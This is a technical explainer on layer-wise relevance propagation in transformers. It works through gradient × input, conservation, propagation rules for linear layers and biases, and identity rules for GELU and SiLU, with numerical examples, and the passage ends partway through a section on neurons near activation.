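# Layer-wise relevance propagation in transformers: conservation rules for GELU, softmax and layer normalization

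## Attributing a transformer's output with gradients

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, explains a single output of a neural network. It passes the output's value backward through the layers, dividing it at each operation among that operation's inputs, until every input of the network has a share. The result is an attribution, a score for each input or internal component that measures how much it contributed to the chosen output.

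The attributions that require the least computation use only derivatives, and LRP is easiest to understand as a correction to them. Derivative-based scores go wrong at several operations in transformers, the networks behind current language models: the activation functions in the MLPs, the softmax and the products in attention, and layer normalization.

### One transformer block

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and then updates the vector at every position through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original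 embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

A block makes two such additions, one from attention and one from a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). With $x$ for the stream entering the block, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, write the layout that most current models share:

$$h = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)).$$

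Attention is the only part that carries information from one position to another. It consists of several heads working in parallel. From the normalized vector $x_j$ at each position, a head computes a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. Its output at position $i$ is then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j,$$

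where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ and the values $v_j$ both depend on the input, so their product is a second nonlinearity, separate from the softmax.

The transformer normalizes the last block's output, $x^{\text{final}}$, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result, $z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x^{\text{final}})$, has one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

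An attribution usually explains a single logit, written $f$ in the formulas below. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so part of any one logit may have no effect on the tokens' relative probabilities. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) therefore explains the difference between two tokens' logits. The propagation works the same way for both targets, because a difference of logits is also a single number computed linearly from the last normalized vector.

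### The nonlinear operations

The plain MLP is a linear map, an activation function $g$ applied to each coordinate, and a second linear map: $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} x)$. The original transformer used ReLU, which is $\max(0, x)$. According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 replaced it with the GELU, or Gaussian error linear unit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define that function, and also discuss its close relative the SiLU:

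$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $x$. Both functions multiply the input by a gate between 0 and 1 that increases with the input. ReLU has the same form, but its gate is either 0 or 1. The soft gate makes GELU curved for positive inputs, where ReLU is a straight line, and makes it dip below zero and come back up for negative inputs.

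Newer models mostly use a gated MLP. Shazeer, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), proposed a family of these, in which two linear maps of the same input meet in a coordinate-by-coordinate product ($\odot$) after one of them has gone through an activation function. The version with SiLU goes by the name SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big].$$

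*Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted variant and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports 52 layers with 19,968 gated units each, so the model multiplies one activation by another about a million times per token, not counting any such multiplications in attention.

Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size. For a vector of $d$ coordinates with mean $\mu$, the two common forms are

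$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}},$$

with learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. Take $x = (3, 4)$, with $\gamma$ all ones, $\beta$ zero and $\epsilon$ negligible. LayerNorm returns $(-1, 1)$ and RMSNorm returns $(0.85, 1.13)$. Most language models released since 2023 use RMSNorm, as *Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes. In both forms the divisor depends on every coordinate, so a change to one input moves all the outputs. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their analysis because, up to a variable scale, it merges into the neighboring weights. For attribution the variable scale is precisely the trouble.

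These formulas do not cover every type of layer in use. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls hybrid architectures a mainstream choice and gives the example of Qwen3.5, which interleaves three Gated DeltaNet layers, a recurrent alternative to softmax attention, with each layer of full attention. In such a model, a rule for softmax applies to only a quarter of the layers that mix information across positions, and the rest need their own rules.

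### Gradient × input

The gradient of $f$ consists of its partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, one per input. Each is the rate at which the logit changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. For an operation with several outputs $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the Jacobian is the matrix of all the partial derivatives $\partial y_j/\partial x_i$. The Jacobian of a linear layer $y = Wx$ is $W$ itself. The Jacobian of an activation function $g$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $g'(x_i)$, because each output depends on only one input.

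Jacobians chain together. Write $\nabla_x f$ for the gradient with respect to $x$ and $J$ for the Jacobian of $y$ with respect to $x$. If the logit depends on $x$ only through $y$, then

$$\nabla_x f = J^\top\, \nabla_y f .$$

The slope for $x_i$ is thus the effect of $x_i$ on each output $y_j$ it feeds, times the effect of that $y_j$ on the logit, summed over these outputs.

Backpropagation applies this formula from the logit down to the embeddings. A single backward pass gives the slope for every input, which is why gradient methods take so little compute.

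Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the value of the input:

$$R_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

An embedding has thousands of coordinates, so a token's score is the sum of $R_i$ over them, which is the dot product of the embedding with its gradient. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024), the gradient captures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the embedding converts it into an estimate of importance.

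For a linear function without a constant term the conversion is exact. Let $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The slope for $x_i$ is $w_i$, so $R_i = w_i x_i$. This is the term that $x_i$ supplies to the sum, so the scores add up to $f(x)$. It is also the effect of setting $x_i$ to zero, since

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) = w_i x_i .$$

Zeroing any group of inputs likewise lowers the output by the sum of the group's scores. Here, the share of the output attributed to an input or group equals the effect of removing it.

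*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference between slope and score with two investments. A linear model predicts total capital in ten years as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and someone puts \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. The scores, each slope times the amount invested, are \$105,000 and \$10,000, so most of the \$115,000 came from the first. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The slopes measure sensitivity, which is the effect of a small change, while the scores measure each investment's contribution to the existing total, which is what an attribution makes a claim about.

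Even a constant term stops the scores from adding up to the output. If the investor also receives a fixed \$5,000, the total rises to \$120,000 but the scores still add up to \$115,000. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) attributes this to the number of parameters, since a linear model of $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters and $D$ scores cannot summarize them all. The problem is milder in recent language models, many of which have no such constants (biases) in their linear layers. Ferrando and colleagues give Llama, PaLM and OLMo as examples.

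### Where the slope misleads

Now take the simplest nonlinear case, a single GELU with one input. Since $\mathrm{GELU}(0) = 0$, setting the input to zero removes the whole output, and there is no other input that could claim a part of it. The contribution of $x$ can only be $\mathrm{GELU}(x)$. Gradient × input gives something else:

| Input $x$ | Output $\mathrm{GELU}(x)$ | Slope at $x$ | Slope × input |
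|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.954 | 1.085 | 2.170 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 1.083 |
| −0.75 | −0.170 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.083 | 0.083 |

At $x = 1$ the score is 29% too large. At $x = -0.75$ the curve is at the bottom of its dip, where it is flat, and the score all but vanishes although the output does not. At $x = -1$ even the sign is wrong. The product rule shows where the error comes from. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, the slope of $x\,\Phi(x)$ is $\Phi(x) + x\varphi(x)$, and therefore

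$$x \cdot \mathrm{GELU}'(x) = \underbrace{x\,\Phi(x)}_{\text{the output}} + \underbrace{x^2 \varphi(x)}_{\text{surplus}} .$$

GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a gate that also depends on $x$, and its slope includes both effects. The slope therefore correctly describes how a small change in $x$ affects the output. But when the slope is multiplied by $x$ to attribute the output, the gate's dependence on $x$ adds an amount that isn't in the output. This excess is largest at $x = \pm\sqrt{2}$, where it reaches 0.29, and it fades for inputs far from zero.

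ReLU does not have this problem because on either side of zero it is a straight line that would pass through the origin, so slope times input equals output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that gradient × input adds up to the output only when $f$ is linear. That is slightly too strict. The scores also add up to the output in networks built from ReLUs and linear layers without biases, because multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

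However, scores that sum to the output do not always match the effect of removing each input. For example, when $f = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output is 2 and the scores are 3 and −1. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 2, not 3, because the ReLU cuts off at zero.

For a product, by contrast, gradient × input scores can sum to more than the output. Sarpong and Commey use $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ to show how attribution methods can disagree without any of them being in error. Gradient × input gives each factor a score of 1, which matches the drop in output when either factor is set to zero. But the two scores sum to 2, while the output is only 1. Gated MLPs and attention contain many such products.

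These errors compound in a deep network because the backward pass multiplies the slopes of successive layers. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) conclude in *XAI for Transformers* that a transformer's gradient reflects the function "only locally" and does not reliably identify contributions. They trace the failure mainly to attention heads and LayerNorm.

Ancona and colleagues proved that a common form of LRP is equivalent to backpropagation with the slope $g'(z)$ of each nonlinearity replaced by $g(z)/z$, the ratio of its output to its input. For a GELU at $x = 1$, this ratio is 0.841, which gives the correct score. But the proof excludes networks that multiply activations together, as gated MLPs and attention do, and it has no term for normalization. Each of these three needs a separate argument.

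It is harder to tell whether a replacement is better. Conservation, the requirement that the shares at every step add up to the amount divided, is easy to check, but a rule can satisfy it without explaining anything, for example by assigning the entire logit to the first token of every prompt. Better evidence comes from removing tokens or overwriting internal activations and comparing the change in the logit with the scores. Ancona and colleagues point out that one number per input is still not enough to describe how inputs interact, so unless the model behaves linearly, some removals will contradict any method's scores.

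## Relevance, propagation rules and conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed LRP to measure how much each pixel of an image contributes to a classifier's output $f(x)$. A positive output means that the object is in the picture, so a pixel with a positive score is evidence for the object and a pixel with a negative score is evidence against it. The paper defines LRP by constraints that the scores must satisfy at every layer rather than by an algorithm, so procedures with quite different results can all count as LRP. Computing the scores requires choosing a propagation rule for each kind of operation in the network.

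### Messages and conservation

An ordinary forward pass first stores every activation, and the output neuron then receives its own value, $f(x)$, as relevance. On the way down, a neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes an amount $R_{i\leftarrow j}$, which Bach and colleagues call a message, to each neuron $i$ that feeds it. The messages must satisfy two equations:

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad\qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

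The left equation expresses conservation, which means that neuron $j$ passes down exactly as much relevance as it has. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares this to Kirchhoff's laws, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. The right equation expresses aggregation, which means that the relevance of a neuron feeding several others is the sum of the messages they send back. In a transformer, the residual stream entering a block feeds both the attention layer and the addition that follows it, so its relevance is the total returned along those two routes.

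Summing the left equation over $j$ and the right one over $i$ adds up the same set of messages. The total is therefore equal in neighboring layers, and by repetition in all of them, from the output layer $L$ down to the inputs at layer 0:

$$f(x) = \sum_j R_j^{(L-1)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(0)} .$$

Conservation at every neuron implies completeness, which requires only that the scores of the inputs add up to the output. The reverse does not hold, since a method could double the total relevance at one layer, halve it at the next, and still be complete. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all subsets of the other inputs, are complete even though their definition doesn't refer to the network's internal layers.

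Ali and colleagues use the stricter property as a diagnostic. If the input scores do not add up to the logit, relevance has appeared or disappeared somewhere, and checking each operation separately shows where. Conservation also puts the scores of hidden neurons on the same scale as the logit, so a relevance of 2 means two units of the logit, whether in the tenth layer or at the input.

### Four rules for a linear layer

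For a linear layer, write $w_{ij}$ for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$, and $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of that input. The output is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, and for the moment the bias $b_j$ is zero. With $z_{ij}^+$ for $\max(0, z_{ij})$, the four rules in common use are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{0-rule:}\quad & R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j
&\qquad \varepsilon\text{-rule:}\quad & R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j \\[4pt]
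\gamma\text{-rule:}\quad & R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k (z_{kj} + \gamma z_{kj}^+)}\,R_j
&\qquad z^+\text{-rule:}\quad & R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j .
\end{aligned}$$

The 0-rule divides relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The γ-rule gives positive contributions extra weight, and as γ grows it approaches the $z^+$-rule, which ignores negative contributions.

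A layer with three inputs and two outputs is enough to show the differences. Let the inputs be $x = (1, 2, 1)$. The first output has weights $(3, 1, -1)$, so the inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1, and $z_1 = 4$. The second output has weights $(-1, 2, -1)$, so the inputs contribute −1, 4 and −1, and $z_2 = 2$. Let the logit be $f = 1.5\,z_1 - 0.5\,z_2 = 5$. The two outputs contribute 6 and −1 to it, so their relevances are $R_1 = 6$ and $R_2 = -1$.

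Under the 0-rule, the first output sends three quarters of its 6 to the first input, two quarters to the second and minus one quarter to the third. Those messages are 4.5, 3 and −1.5. The second output divides its −1 into 0.5, −2 and 0.5. Adding the messages for each input gives 5, 1 and −1. The other rules follow the same steps with different proportions:

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
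|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 5.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 5.00 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 3.93 | 1.07 | −0.87 | 4.13 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 4.62 | 1.19 | −0.81 | 5.00 |
| $z^+$-rule | 3.60 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

This network is linear ($f = 5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - x_3$), so each input's contribution to the logit is known exactly. Setting the inputs to zero one at a time changes the logit by exactly the amounts that the 0-rule assigns. The γ-rule and the $z^+$-rule conserve relevance equally well but assign the wrong amounts, and the $z^+$-rule does not show that the third input lowers the logit.

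The other rules exist because the 0-rule can be unstable in deep networks. Suppose that contributions of 3 and −2.99 nearly cancel, leaving an output of 0.01, and that this output has relevance 1. The 0-rule then sends down 300 and −299. With ε = 0.1, the messages shrink to about 27.3 and −27.2, but 91% of the neuron's relevance is lost. The table uses ε = 1, which is far too large for practical use, to make this loss visible.

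The γ-rule reduces noise in relevance scores by damping contributions whose sign is opposite to that of $z_j$. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) attributes this noise in deep networks to gradients that fluctuate erratically with the input. When $z_j$ is negative, its version of the rule strengthens the negative contributions instead of the positive ones. Older formulas, such as the one in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* (default γ = 0.25), strengthen positive weights. The two versions agree when a neuron's output is positive and its inputs are all nonnegative, as they are after a ReLU. They can differ after GELU or SiLU, which also produce negative activations.

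The choice of rule for the linear layers matters a lot for images. Achtibat and colleagues tested Ali and colleagues' method on a vision transformer by removing parts of the image in order of relevance. Their score was the area between the curves for removing the least relevant parts first and the most relevant parts first. It was 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule, but the γ-rule needs tuning for each model and dataset. They saw no visible noise in language models, where they use the ε-rule in every linear layer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, also describe the ε-rule as the one that works well for language.

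*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derives the 0-rule and the $z^+$-rule from different choices of a comparison point for each neuron.

### Gradient × input as a propagation rule

Gradient × input doesn't look like a way of dividing anything, but Ali and colleagues rewrite it as one. Take any operation with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$. The gradient × input scores on its two sides are

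$$R(x_i) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad R(y_j) = y_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The chain rule connects the two gradients: $\partial f/\partial x_i = \sum_j (\partial y_j/\partial x_i)(\partial f/\partial y_j)$. Multiplying both sides by $x_i$ and replacing $\partial f/\partial y_j$ with $R(y_j)/y_j$ gives

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \underbrace{\frac{x_i}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}}_{\text{share of } y_j \text{ that goes to } x_i} R(y_j),$$

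with the convention that $0/0 = 0$. Gradient × input is thus a propagation rule with its own shares, and the test for conservation is whether the shares of each output add up to one. For a single output $y$ their sum is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{y}\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}.$$

If all the inputs grow by one percent, $y$ grows by about $\kappa$ percent. The scaling argument that *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* applies to a whole ReLU network therefore works for each operation separately. An operation conserves relevance under gradient × input when scaling its inputs scales its output by the same factor.

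| Operation | κ | Relevance under gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer without bias | 1 | conserved |
| ReLU with positive input | 1 | conserved |
| GELU at $x = 1$ | 1.29 | 29% too much |
| GELU at $x = -1$ | −0.53 | wrong sign |
| Product of two activations | 2 | doubled |
| RMSNorm with negligible $\epsilon$ | 0 | vanishes |

The last value is zero because RMSNorm's output does not depend on the norm of its input. So some of a transformer's nonlinear operations add relevance and others destroy it. In a deep model these errors can partly cancel in the final sum, so a check of completeness alone could miss them.

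The first two rows show why people noticed little difference between LRP and gradient × input in older networks. For a linear layer, $\partial y_j/\partial x_i = w_{ij}$, so the share is $x_i w_{ij}/z_j$, which is the 0-rule. A ReLU passes relevance on unchanged because its slope times its input equals its output. Each step of the 0-rule, from the output down, therefore matches a step of gradient × input, and the two methods give identical scores at the input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proves this for networks with piecewise linear activations. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) also proves it for networks of ReLUs and max-pooling.

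In a bias-free ReLU network, the 0-rule therefore gives the same result as gradient × input but takes more computation. So a transformer's linear layers need no correction if the 0-rule is adequate for them, and all the useful changes concern the operations with $\kappa \neq 1$.

Since $R(x_i)$ is the activation times a gradient in this case, it is natural to write relevance as a product for other rules too:

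$$R_i = x_i\,c_i .$$

The factor $c_i$ takes the place of the gradient. *RelP* (2025) calls such a factor a propagation coefficient. Under the 0-rule, the coefficients in the example above are 5, 0.5 and −1, the true slopes of the logit. Under the $z^+$-rule they are 3.6, 0.7 and 0. Coefficients move down through the layers much as gradients do. For the γ-rule with nonnegative inputs and a positive $z_j$, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* gives a recursion that amounts to

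$$c_i = \sum_j \big(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+\big)\,\frac{z_j}{\sum_k x_k\big(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+\big)}\;c_j ,$$

which becomes the ordinary chain rule when γ is zero. The review interprets it as a smoothed gradient with a bias toward positive values. Coefficients are also useful by themselves, because one can multiply them by something other than the activation. *RelP* multiplies them by the difference between a component's activations on two prompts.

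### Where relevance goes missing

The four rules conserve relevance exactly only without biases, and the ε-rule not even then. For a linear layer with a positive output $z_j$, Bach and colleagues give the amount that reaches the inputs as

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j + \varepsilon}{z_j + \varepsilon}\right).$$

With no bias and ε = 1, the first output in the example passes on 4/5 of its relevance and the second passes on 2/3, which is why the sum in the table is 4.13. As ε becomes very large, the stabilizer absorbs nearly all the relevance.

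A bias can absorb relevance or add to it. If the first output had a bias of 1, $z_1$ would be 5 and $R_1$ would be 7.5, of which the inputs would receive 6 and the bias 1.5. With a bias of −2, $z_1$ would be 2 and $R_1$ would be 3. The inputs would still receive 6, twice the neuron's relevance, and the bias would receive −3.

Achtibat and colleagues distinguish three ways of dealing with this. One can let the bias keep its share, as if it were an extra input with the constant value 1, which is how Bach and colleagues treat it. One can redistribute that share equally among the real inputs. Or one can omit the bias from the denominator. For the bias of −2, the first output's messages are:

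| Treatment | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb | 4.50 | 3.00 | −1.50 | −3.00 |
| Redistribute | 3.50 | 2.00 | −2.50 | none |
| Omit | 2.25 | 1.50 | −0.75 | none |

Every row adds up to 3, but only the first row has the right scores for the inputs. Removing input 1 lowers the logit through this output by $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$, whatever the bias is. The two treatments that make the input scores alone add up to the total change correct scores to get there.

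Redistributing the bias and omitting it can also fail outright. Redistribution gives relevance to inputs whose value is zero. If input 3 were zero, it would still receive −1, and the 0-rule in the layer below would have to divide by an activation of zero. Omission can reverse the sign of an input's relevance. With a bias of −5, $z_1$ is −1 and $R_1$ is −1.5. Leaving out the bias gives input 1 three quarters of $R_1$, or −1.13, although input 1 still raises the logit by 4.5.

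Absorption is therefore the safest default for linear layers, as long as one counts the bias's share when checking the sum. Arras and colleagues suggest testing an implementation by setting all of the model's biases to zero and checking whether the input scores add up to the new logit. Many language models have no biases, so they lose little relevance this way. But the same three options apply to the softmax, which has nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

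### Frozen factors

One can implement LRP literally by writing a function for each operation that takes in relevance from above and returns messages. An easier way is to freeze factors, which are parts of the computation, so that the backward pass treats them as constants and no gradient flows through them. In PyTorch, one call to `detach()` freezes a factor. This doesn't change the forward pass or the model's outputs.

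For $y = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the output is 9 but the slope is 6, so gradient × input gives 18. If we instead write the square as $x \cdot [x]$, where the bracketed factor is frozen (treated as a constant), the slope becomes 3 and the score becomes $3 \times 3 = 9$, which matches the output. Freezing enough factors makes an operation linear for the backward pass, and gradient × input conserves relevance for linear operations without a constant term. Ali and colleagues correct attention and LayerNorm by freezing the attention weights and the normalization scale, then running ordinary gradient × input.

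Arras and colleagues proved that the other rules in use for transformers have similar implementations. For the $z^+$-rule, let $z_j^{\text{pos}}$ be the sum of the positive contributions to output $j$ (including the bias, if it is positive), and compute the output as

$$\hat z_j = z_j^{\text{pos}} \left[\frac{z_j}{z_j^{\text{pos}}}\right].$$

The value is still $z_j$, but gradients flow only through the positive contributions. In the example, the first output has $z_1^{\text{pos}} = 5$ and a frozen ratio of 4/5. Input 1 has a weight of 3, and the logit depends on the first output with slope 1.5, so input 1's coefficient is $3 \times 0.8 \times 1.5 = 3.6$. The second output adds nothing because input 1 contributes negatively to it. The result matches the table.

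Some rules scale a gradient instead of blocking it. For a product of two activations, Arras and colleagues freeze half of the output, which halves the gradient to both factors and reduces κ from 2 to 1. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of a replacement model, a copy of the network with an identical forward pass and a modified backward pass.

This approach also has the numerical advantage of avoiding the division by $z_j$ that makes the stabilizer necessary in an explicit ε-rule. Arras and colleagues point out that ε can therefore be exactly zero. The same backward pass also gives the relevance of every hidden neuron, as its activation times its modified gradient.

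Computing LRP as a modified gradient takes about as much computation as one ordinary gradient. Ali and colleagues state that their version runs at least as fast as gradient × input because freezing removes some of the derivatives. Arras and colleagues timed the modified gradient for AttnLRP, the rule set of Achtibat and colleagues, against LXT, a library that computes the rules explicitly. The modified gradient was 1.8 to 2 times faster on a BERT model and 1.5 to 1.6 times faster on a Llama model with a billion parameters. LXT's documentation, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, now describes the library's explicit version as slow.

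Even explicit rules take little compute compared with methods that rerun the model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* reports 204 LRP explanations per second on an image classifier, against 2.4 for a method that covers one patch at a time. For text, removing tokens one at a time takes a forward pass per token, so the gap widens as the prompt gets longer.

### Equal shares

Any choice of frozen factors that leaves a linear operation conserves relevance, so it is easy to invent rules that pass the conservation test. The simplest divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. In the three-input example, the first output sends 2 to each input and the second sends −0.33. Each input therefore receives 1.67, for a total of 5, and relevance is conserved at every neuron.

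The scores are still useless. Input 3 gets 1.67, although removing it would raise the logit by 1. Worse, the calculation doesn't use the weights, so in a fully connected network of any depth, each of the $n$ inputs receives $f(x)/n$. In a transformer where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, equal shares would tend to favor the first tokens of every prompt because more positions attend to them.

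Bach and colleagues recognized this problem from the start and gave their own counterexample, which divides the output in proportion to each contribution's absolute size. Applied directly to $f = 5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - x_3$, it assigns 3.57, 0.71 and 0.71, so an input that lowers the output gets the same score as one that raises it. They suggested adding an ordering constraint that, of two positive contributions to a neuron with positive output and relevance, the larger should not receive less relevance. Equal shares also satisfy this constraint, since it permits ties and doesn't cover negative contributions.

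Achtibat and colleagues also require a decomposition to approximate the function's behavior as closely as possible. This rules out equal shares for a sum, where each term's contribution is explicit. For a product of two activations, setting either factor to zero removes the whole output, so there is no reason to assign more of it to one factor than the other. Achtibat and colleagues therefore split the relevance equally between them.

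## Rules for MLP nonlinearities: GELU, SiLU and gated layers

In a transformer's MLPs, LRP needs one rule for the activation function and, in gated models, another for the product of two activations. An activation function takes one number and returns one number, so conservation alone determines its rule. A product has two inputs, and any split of the relevance between them conserves the total, so choosing a split requires another argument or evidence about which works better.

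### The identity rule

Suppose that $y = g(x)$ and that $y$ has relevance $R_y$. The only neuron that can receive a message from $y$ is $x$, so conservation requires

$$R_x = R_y .$$

This is the identity rule, which Achtibat and colleagues use for every operation with one input and one output. To implement it as a modified gradient, Arras and colleagues write the output as $x$ times the ratio $g(x)/x$ and freeze the ratio. For GELU the ratio is the gate $\Phi(x)$, so the modified operation is

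$$\hat y = x\,[\Phi(x)] .$$

Freezing the gate $\Phi(x)$ leaves the output at $\mathrm{GELU}(x)$ but changes the slope from the true derivative $\Phi(x) + x\varphi(x)$ to $\Phi(x)$, which removes the term $x\varphi(x)$ that caused the surplus. If $c_y$ is the coefficient of the output, the coefficient of the input is $\Phi(x)\,c_y$, and multiplying by $x$ gives $x\,\Phi(x)\,c_y = y\,c_y = R_y$.

The choice of which factor to freeze matters because freezing conserves relevance only when the remaining expression is linear in the input. Freezing $x$ in $[x]\,\Phi(x)$ leaves $\Phi$, which is not linear. The slope is then $x\varphi(x)$, and at $x = 1$ the score is 0.242 for an output of 0.841.

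The same rule works for SiLU with $\sigma(x)$ as the frozen gate. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) derives it for Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer that also uses SiLU. The paper shows that plain gradient × input adds a surplus of $x^2\sigma'(x)$ times the slope of the logit with respect to the SiLU output. The factor $x^2\sigma'(x)$ peaks at 0.44 near $x = \pm 2.4$, which is higher and farther from zero than GELU's peak of 0.29.

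At $x = 0$ the ratio $g(x)/x$ is undefined. Arras and colleagues set the output to a constant zero there, which blocks the gradient. Writing the gate as $\Phi(x)$ or $\sigma(x)$ avoids the division. Either way, the neuron has no relevance to pass on because its output is zero. The rule would be unsafe for a function such as the sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at zero, because a neuron with a value of zero could receive relevance.

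Two neurons are enough to show what the correction does. Let their inputs be 1 and −1, and let the logit be the sum of their outputs:

| | Neuron with $x = 1$ | Neuron with $x = -1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.841 | −0.159 | 0.683 |
| Identity rule | 0.841 | −0.159 | 0.683 |
| Gradient × input | 1.083 | 0.083 | 1.167 |

Gradient × input overstates the total by 71% and gives the second neuron a positive score, although that neuron's output lowers the logit. Both neurons' scores are too high by 0.242, because $x^2\varphi(x)$ has the same value at $x$ and $-x$.

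If the next layer subtracts the second output instead of adding it, the logit is exactly 1, of which the neurons contribute 0.841 and 0.159. Gradient × input assigns them 1.083 and −0.083, which also add up to 1, so a completeness test would not detect the errors.

Suppose that the first neuron's input of 1 is the sum of contributions 3 and −2 from the layer below. The identity rule passes on 2.52 and −1.68, and gradient × input passes on 3.25 and −2.17. The ratio between the two contributions is the same in both cases, because the error multiplies all the relevance passed down through a neuron by one factor, here 1.29. The error does change how much the neuron counts relative to others, whose factors may be close to 1 or, as for the neuron at −1, negative.

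Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, regard LRP as incompatible with GELU because LRP presumes activation functions that are never negative. Following earlier work, they propagate relevance only through positive contributions. In the example with the logit of 0.683, this would give all the relevance to the first neuron and none to the second, even though the second lowers the logit. The identity rule needs no such filter, because conservation does not depend on the sign of an activation. A neuron that lowers the logit by 0.159 correctly receives a relevance of −0.159.

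According to Arras and colleagues, the first implementations for transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, used LRP rules only inside attention and omitted the MLP's activation function. They credit Eberle and colleagues with the first implementation for a complete transformer, in 2023.

### Neurons close to switching on or off

One objection to the identity rule is that it ignores how close a neuron is to switching on or off. GELU outputs about −0.100 at both $x = -0.25$ and $x = -1.5$, so the identity rule gives two such neurons almost the same relevance if the next layer weights them equally. Yet raising both inputs by 1 would change the first output to 0.58 and the second to −0.15. The first neuron is closer to becoming active, and GELU's slopes at the original inputs, 0.30 and −0.13, reflect this.

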